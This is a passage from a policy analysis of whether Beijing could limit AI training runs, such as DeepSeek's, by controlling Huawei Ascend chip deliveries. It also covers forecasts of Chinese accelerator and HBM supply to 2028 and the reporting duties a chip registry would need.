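Better training algorithms cause a similar problem. If, for illustration, they halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a run that takes 37,000 chips today would take about 9,000 in two years. Officials would have to keep tightening the quota to hold models to the same level of ability.

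Developers can also train on Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek has mostly done so. It used them to train its V4 model, according to two industry sources cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. Huawei has said its processors handled part of the training for V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek may have rented the Nvidia chips abroad, but The Business Times could not establish how it got access to them.

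Developers may also train on smuggled chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek tried Huawei's and other Chinese chips, found the results too poor and switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports that data centres in other countries installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips and passed an inspection, after which the machines were dismantled and shipped to China. These reports rely on unnamed sources. If they are right, Beijing could have withheld every Ascend from DeepSeek without stopping its most important training runs.

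The new American limits on renting chips abroad could change this, because they make Chinese developers more dependent on Huawei.

### Checking a condition after delivery

Officials would need to keep checking, because DeepSeek's reported plans changed within months. In September 2026 DeepSeek did not intend to train models on its 950DTs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*. In October, Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that DeepSeek meant to start training on them by the end of the year. In November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek would use Ascends to train V5, its next major model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

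DeepSeek may have changed its mind, or the sources may have known about different parts of its plans. It may also use different chips for V5 from those it ordered for Inner Mongolia. In any case, an official who in September approved a delivery for inference could have been wrong about its purpose by November.

To enforce a condition, officials would need regular data on how the chips were being used, or inspectors who could examine training records on site. Xiamen's hourly reports on rented machines provide some of this data, but no public document describes a similar system for clusters that developers own and use themselves. Huawei's engineers at DeepSeek's offices might notice a large training run, but they are there to make such runs work, so they would be poorly suited to act as inspectors.

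### Whether Beijing would slow a national champion

Almost all the public evidence shows Beijing trying to speed up domestic AI and get developers to use Chinese chips. For example, Liu and Osawa report in *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models* that DeepSeek decided to train some smaller models on Huawei's chips after the government pressed technology companies to use more local hardware.

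China also has a reason to hurry, because its developers are trying to catch up. The Decoder reports that Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team put the chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent at best. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the gap narrowed in the summer of 2026. Still, a government whose companies are catching up has less reason to slow them than one whose companies are comfortably ahead.

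The draft export rules are the closest thing to evidence of restraint. The commerce and science ministries proposed them on 16 October 2026. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that:

- took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
- has at least 2 trillion parameters
- ranks among the world's best on any of several measures.

A commerce ministry spokesperson said the government wanted to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives 15 November as the end of the public consultation.

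The proposal shows that Chinese ministries are willing to regulate models by how much compute was used to train them. But a company could train a model with ten times the threshold amount of compute and use it inside China without an export licence. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property. It also notes that companies have an incentive to release large models before the final rules take effect, so the draft may speed up some work in the short term.

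Beijing has nevertheless accepted some setbacks for its AI developers. It has kept most approved H200s out of the mainland while firms were short of chips for training. The Next Web's *DeepSeek is reportedly designing its own AI chip to sidestep US curbs* reports that the failed training runs on Ascends also delayed DeepSeek's R2 repeatedly, but does not say whether officials had asked DeepSeek to use Ascends. So Beijing may be willing to slow a leading developer if it thinks this will help the chip industry. That is weak evidence that it would slow one to make AI safer, because withholding Ascends would hurt both the developer and the chip industry.

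The motive could change after a serious accident, or if China made an agreement with the United States like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Beijing would then want to show that its companies were keeping to a limit, and a developer that ignored the limit would be a diplomatic problem. Until then, Beijing's ability to restrain DeepSeek is little evidence that officials would do so.

### What DeepSeek and Huawei need from each other

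DeepSeek's dependence on Huawei is growing. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the 950 as the core training hardware for V5. DeepSeek's prices also depend on Huawei's supply. The Standard reported that DeepSeek said in April that V4-Pro could become much cheaper once Huawei shipped 950 supernodes at scale.

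If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Ascends, Huawei could slow the training by delivering late, and officials could ask Huawei to do so. DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia, as it did with R2, but this would take time and might require chips it can't legally get.

Huawei also needs DeepSeek, whose software and design advice would be harder to replace than its order. At the quoted price, that order is worth about $5.9 billion, or half of what Huawei expected to earn from AI processors in 2026, but during a shortage Huawei could easily sell the chips to someone else. Epoch AI thinks cooperation on software and design could start a cycle in which demanding customers expose faults, Huawei fixes them, and the better chips attract more demanding customers. Epoch says this cycle is still at an early stage.

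Other developers know that R2 failed on Ascends, and many still prefer Nvidia for training, so a successful V5 would be the best advertisement Huawei could get. If Huawei held back DeepSeek's chips at the government's request, it would delay the model most likely to change their minds. Beijing also wants to show that Ascends can train such a model, so the first very large run it could control through Ascend deliveries may be one it particularly wants to succeed.

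DeepSeek is also trying to avoid being tied to one chip supplier. TileLang, the programming language it uses for much of its Ascend software, also supports chips from Nvidia and other makers, according to Exame. In July 2026 three people told Reuters that DeepSeek was in the early stages of developing its own inference chip (Zawya, *China's DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say*). A successful chip would make DeepSeek less dependent on Huawei, but The Next Web cites analysts who think any domestic processor would probably have to be made by SMIC. DeepSeek would then compete with Huawei for wafers at SMIC, where officials reportedly favour Huawei.

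### How strong the lever is

There are good reasons to think that control of deliveries gives Beijing unusually strong influence over training. Huawei is the only seller of Ascend chips, depends on the state for factory capacity, and has customers who would struggle to find a substitute. A threat to future supply can affect even companies that already own many chips, as when Tencent and Alibaba warned of changes to their plans within days of the American rules of November 2026.

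Fast growth also makes control over new chips more valuable. If China's AI capacity keeps growing at its recent pace, chips installed over the next twelve months will provide about 64 per cent of the total a year from now. A government that controlled all new deliveries for that year would decide who received most of the country's computing power. But most new accelerators are not Ascends, so Beijing would also need influence over the other suppliers.

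The counterargument is that controlling deliveries affects only how quickly developers can expand. A developer that already has enough chips can train what it likes until someone inspects its machines, and if officials refuse it more chips, it can use rented or smuggled ones. The evidence fits this view better. Controlling Ascend deliveries could probably delay or prevent a training run on the scale of Grok 4 if officials acted early, but it could do little about runs as large as China's biggest so far.

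Beijing also has more direct ways to control companies than withholding chips. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore, and a Chinese security review later led to the deal's reversal, according to ChinaTalk. If the government wanted to stop a training run, it could probably order the developer to stop it, and the delivery records would help inspectors find the machines.

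## What happens to the record as domestic supply grows

Inspectors could still use Huawei's delivery records after the shortage ends, as long as only a few companies make the chips. Even plentiful goods are easier to count when they pass through few places. Water is plentiful, but a city's water company meters every household because all the water comes through its pipes. Smuggled memory is very scarce, but it passes through so many dealers that nobody can count it. More domestic supply should eventually shorten the queue for Ascends, but it will make the record less complete only if the chips also come from more makers or pass through more intermediaries.

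Supply has already grown a lot without becoming less concentrated. Based on the IDC totals and growth rates in Baptista and Pan, suppliers other than Nvidia shipped about 690,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2025 and 1.33 million in the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped just over 300,000 of these in the first period and 572,000 in the second, roughly 43 per cent each time.

### Forecasts to 2028

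| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers a month | 60,000 | 80,000 | – | Patel and colleagues |
| CXMT's wafers a month, all memory, at year end | 350,000 | 420,000 | 500,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| CXMT's wafers a month for HBM, at year end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% | Epoch AI |
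| Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM | 73 times | – | 11 times | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per GB of memory | 2.7 times | – | 9 times | Epoch AI |

The last two rows compare Nvidia with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. Based on these rows, Epoch expects that by 2028 Huawei will be held back less by memory and more by the weakness of its chips. Weak chips don't limit how many Huawei can make, but customers need more of them for the same work, so they may keep queuing.

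Epoch expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone. We can roughly check this from another of its figures. It says that ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB, so the domestic supply is about

$40 billion ÷ $15 ÷ 10 ≈ 267 million GB

A 960DT has 288 GB of memory, so this supply is enough for about 930,000 of them, or 940,000 H100-equivalents. That is only slightly more than the 880,000 H100-equivalents Epoch expects in 2026, when Huawei still has Korean memory and also sells 950PRs. On this forecast, two years of rapid growth at CXMT would mainly replace the foreign stockpile.

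Even that assumes the government keeps pressing CXMT to make HBM. Wang and colleagues think CXMT may skip HBM3 for the faster HBM3E, which is harder to stack. Reportedly, no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November 2026, so the ramp-up could easily be a year late.

SMIC's wafer supply looks less likely to limit Huawei. The 960DT will use the same process as the 950, so doubling the speed might take four dies of the 950's size. On that assumption, with a 58 per cent yield and one package in five failing, 930,000 of the chips would take about 4,700 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2027. At a 10 per cent yield, they would take about a third of that capacity. Exame quotes Allen Chang of Goldman Sachs as saying that Chinese factories' expansion plans have exceeded analysts' expectations, although he still counts capacity and access to equipment among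 the bottlenecks.

Huawei has also moved up the 960DT by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and the 960PR by one quarter, to the third quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Launching earlier doesn't increase the memory supply. Epoch assumes that the 950DTs shipped in 2026 have 96 GB each, not the full 144 GB. The 960DT has twice the rated speed of that version but three times the memory, so each GB would support a third less computing power. With the same memory supply, Huawei would make fewer but faster chips, and a ledger that counted packages without recording the model would show output falling.

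Demand will probably grow too. Huawei says that clusters of about 100,000 chips are now standard for training some of the largest models, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. A year's supply of 930,000 chips would fill only nine clusters of that size.

A surplus looks more plausible around 2030. In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, China's memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year.

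### More chip designers

Huawei's Chinese rivals are still much smaller. The chip counts below are IDC's percentages multiplied by its total of 2.008 million accelerators for the first half of 2026.

| Supplier | Share | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | About 60,000 |
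| Others, excluding Nvidia | 19% | About 380,000 |

The "others" matter more for a ledger than their size suggests. IDC tracks 11 Chinese chipmakers, but Baptista and Pan give shares for only five. The "others" presumably include MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, along with any foreign suppliers apart from Nvidia. An official with complete records from the five named Chinese firms would still miss about 29 per cent of non-Nvidia accelerators.

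Cambricon wants to grow fastest. It was aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But only about 20 per cent of its largest dies worked, and it shipped 100,000 chips in the first half, so it would need to ship 400,000 in the second. Its third-quarter revenue was a little more than double the year before, and some of that increase presumably came from higher prices. It will therefore probably miss the target.

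Alibaba and Baidu create a different problem because they use their own chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, can supply Alibaba's cloud without an outside sale, so a register of sales could miss the transfer. Exame reports that more than 650 outside customers were using T-Head chips through the cloud by August 2026, but a register of deliveries would list only Alibaba as the holder. The next model, the Zhenwu V900, should enter mass production in early 2027, according to Exame.

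Better software could help the smaller suppliers. In *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Chen (2026) reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their hardware to run SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release. This is modest evidence, since the model appears from its name to have only 9 billion parameters and the article gives no sales figures. But if customers can switch suppliers easily, officials will learn less about what those customers own from a record of Ascend chips alone.

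### Factories, memory makers and packagers

More chip designers don't necessarily mean more factories. Huawei and Cambricon both depend on SMIC, and the American rules of November 2026 may push other designers there. Samsung and TSMC now need a licence to make advanced chips for Chinese companies, and both have halted some shipments, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Chinese designers that lose access to these foundries will have to compete for wafers in China, so a count of AI chips at SMIC should become more complete.

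Huawei's own factories would make the record harder to verify. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing to $7.3 billion in two years, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer in 2024. They think it wants to make the processor dies and memory and do the packaging itself. If it succeeds, officials will have fewer companies to ask, but they will lose an independent check. They could now compare SMIC's count of dies with Huawei's count of finished chips, but Huawei would then supply both numbers.

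Memory production and packaging are likely to spread across more companies. Epoch expects XMC, JHICC and Swaysure to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, and CXMT already sends work to outside packaging firms. Patel and colleagues say China encourages several companies to compete to develop the same capability. This may increase output, but an official who relied on memory records would have to add each new company to the list.

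### More buyers and a second-hand market

At the earlier average of about fifteen supernodes per customer, the 1,000 deployed by late 2026 would belong to about 67 customers.

Smaller systems would bring in more buyers because many more companies could afford them, and a smaller share of those buyers would be well known. The Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the system's maximum, according to Tom's Hardware. At the operators' price of 644,000 yuan per card, the full system would cost about 5.3 billion yuan and the smaller one about 660 million.

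910Cs are the chips most likely to change hands. Epoch's estimates imply that Huawei will have made just over 1 million of them by the end of 2026. Huawei now plans a new generation every year, so large owners may start selling their 910Cs once they can replace them, though they have little reason to sell during a shortage. Huawei's invoice records the first sale, but a tax invoice may be the only record of a later sale between two private companies, and a transfer within one company may not produce even that.

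If a tenth of the 910Cs changed owner each year and nobody told the register, after three years about

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

of its entries for them would name the wrong owner.

### Exports

Ascend exports are tiny for now. Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 chips, and the US State Department was trying to beat that offer with a bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). The offer includes 1,408 950-series chips for a training cloud, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي* (2026).

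Malaysia is seriously considering Huawei hardware for a national AI programme worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, identifies the chip as the 910C and reports that nobody had signed anything by early September. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on Ascend systems at 335,000 yuan per card, the most China Mobile could have paid in its earlier rounds, it would get about 10,000 cards. Those cards and the Egyptian offer together would be less than 1 per cent of the Ascends Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

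Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei already exports limited volumes of Ascend chips to countries where demand is particularly strong, and it will probably export more once the shortage at home eases. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. Customs should record legal exports, but the Chinese register might no longer show who uses the chips. A Chinese developer could also rent them back from a foreign owner.

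### Three scenarios for 2028

These scenarios cover accelerators from all Chinese designers. Huawei is on course to make about 1.5 million in 2026, and the other designers together will make about the same number if their output in the second half of the year matches the first, so the scenarios start at 3 million. The other numbers in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the record would change.

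| | Shortage persists | Supply doubles, same makers | Supply spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2028 | 3 million | 3.5 million | 6 million |
| Designers who hold delivery records | 11 | 11 | 25 |
| Foundries making their dies | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Average purchase | 5,760 chips | 2,880 chips | 1,000 chips |
| Buyers | About 520 | About 1,200 | About 6,000 |
| Likely blind spot | Smuggled parts and rented capacity | Resale and cloud tenants | Small makers and mixed clusters |

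In the shortage case, the average purchase is 5,760 chips, or fifteen supernodes of 384 chips each. The number of buyers is the total number of chips divided by the average purchase. Real purchases vary widely in size, so a few large buyers would still hold a good part of the total in every case.

If CXMT's HBM arrives late, the stockpile of Korean HBM is gone, and smuggling fills only part of the gap, the shortage will persist. Huawei will still choose among customers, and officials will still be able to pressure developers waiting for chips. The record of domestic chips will stay short and fairly reliable, but developers who can't get Ascends will look for computing power elsewhere, and much of what they find won't be in any Chinese record.

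If supply, measured in computing power, doubles with the same makers, Huawei would need to make 1.76 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 820,000 more than its Chinese HBM supports. About 810,000 960PRs would cover the gap if Huawei could make them with slower memory. That is only slightly more than the 750,000 950PRs it planned for 2026. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that it intends to avoid HBM again. But the 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, so slower memory seems possible.

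Because the new chips are twice as fast, Huawei would double its computing power with only about 16 per cent more packages than in 2026. The table applies the same increase to the other designers. Officials would still need records from only 11 companies, but they would have to track more first owners and probably an active second-hand market. They would also lose most of the leverage they get from making developers wait.

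**Supply spreads over many makers.** In this scenario, newer designers sell large numbers of smaller accelerators, some of them, like MetaX's, made on older processes. A buyer might combine chips from four brands in one data centre, so no single supplier would know the cluster's size. The largest clusters would probably still stand out because of their electricity use, but a medium-sized one could easily escape notice.

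The shortage will probably continue through 2027, and supply from the same makers could then double in 2028 if CXMT meets its targets. Supply is unlikely to spread to many other companies by then, at least for the most capable chips, because every designer needs scarce advanced wafers and most also need HBM. Under Epoch's assumptions, the share of Chinese HBM going to Huawei's rivals would rise from about 23 per cent in 2026 to 32 per cent in 2028, leaving Huawei with more than two-thirds.

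### Whether total coverage could rise anyway

There is a good case that Beijing's overall record of AI compute would improve even as rationing disappeared, because firms that could buy enough Ascends would have less need to rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. The new American rules also discourage firms from using these chips. The developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's B300 chips after the rules came out, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

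A rough calculation with only two channels shows how strong this effect could be. At the end of 2026 China holds at most 1.36 million H100-equivalents of Ascends, and its firms rent about 1 million abroad. Suppose the record covers 95 per cent of the Ascends and 10 per cent of the rented chips:

(1.36 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.10) ÷ 2.36 ≈ 59 per cent

Now suppose that Huawei reaches the doubling case in 2028, after making 1.32 million H100-equivalents in 2027. The Ascend stock would then be about 4.44 million, ignoring retirements. If resale cut coverage of Ascends to 85 per cent and rented capacity halved, total coverage would be

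(4.44 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.10) ÷ 4.94 ≈ 77 per cent

The record's coverage of Ascends could fall to about 65 per cent before total coverage dropped below its 2026 level. If firms kept renting 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, total coverage would still be 71 per cent, so most of the improvement comes from the larger Ascend stock.

The calculation leaves out Nvidia chips inside China, which could change the answer. Developers may want Ascends in addition to Nvidia chips. Alibaba, for example, designs its own accelerators and still orders from Nvidia. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take most of the market, but the record would improve less if the remaining tenth included the most powerful chips and arrived through smugglers. Total coverage probably rises if supply grows at the existing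 makers, but it could fall if supply spreads to dozens of companies that don't have to report.

### What a registry would have to add

Much of a delivery record doesn't depend on rationing. Huawei will still send invoices when nobody has to queue, and officials could still ask for them. But customers will lose their reason to cooperate, because a developer that can buy from several suppliers next week no longer risks its next delivery by lying.

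A deliberate registry would therefore need legal duties in place of the queue:

- Every chip designer reports each package that passes its final test, with the model and a permanent serial number. This includes chips that a company makes for its own cloud.
- Buyers report where they install the chips, and data centres use the same serial numbers in their own reports.
- Owners report resales, exports and scrapped chips, and the old owner remains responsible until the new one confirms the transfer.
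- Cloud providers name tenants who rent more than a set amount of computing power, including those who rent through a reseller.
- Holders of very large clusters declare what they use them for, and inspectors can check.

Penalties could make owners report, but a benefit might work better for resales. For instance, if Huawei honoured warranties only for the registered owner, a second-hand buyer would have a reason to register. That would not help with chips whose warranties had expired.

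The registry would also need a threshold, because tracking every small server would cost a lot and reveal little. Officials should set it in computing power rather than number of chips, because newer chips are faster. If the registry exempted owners with fewer than 384 chips, for example, a developer just under that limit would need about two years and four months to perform 10²⁵ operations on 950DTs at 35 per cent utilisation, but only about 14 months on 960DTs. Officials should also add up the holdings of companies under common control, so that a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting its chips among subsidiaries.

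Beijing would find this easier to introduce while there are still only 11 designers to register. Chips sold before the duty began would need a separate count, and by the end of 2026 they will include more than 2 million Ascends.
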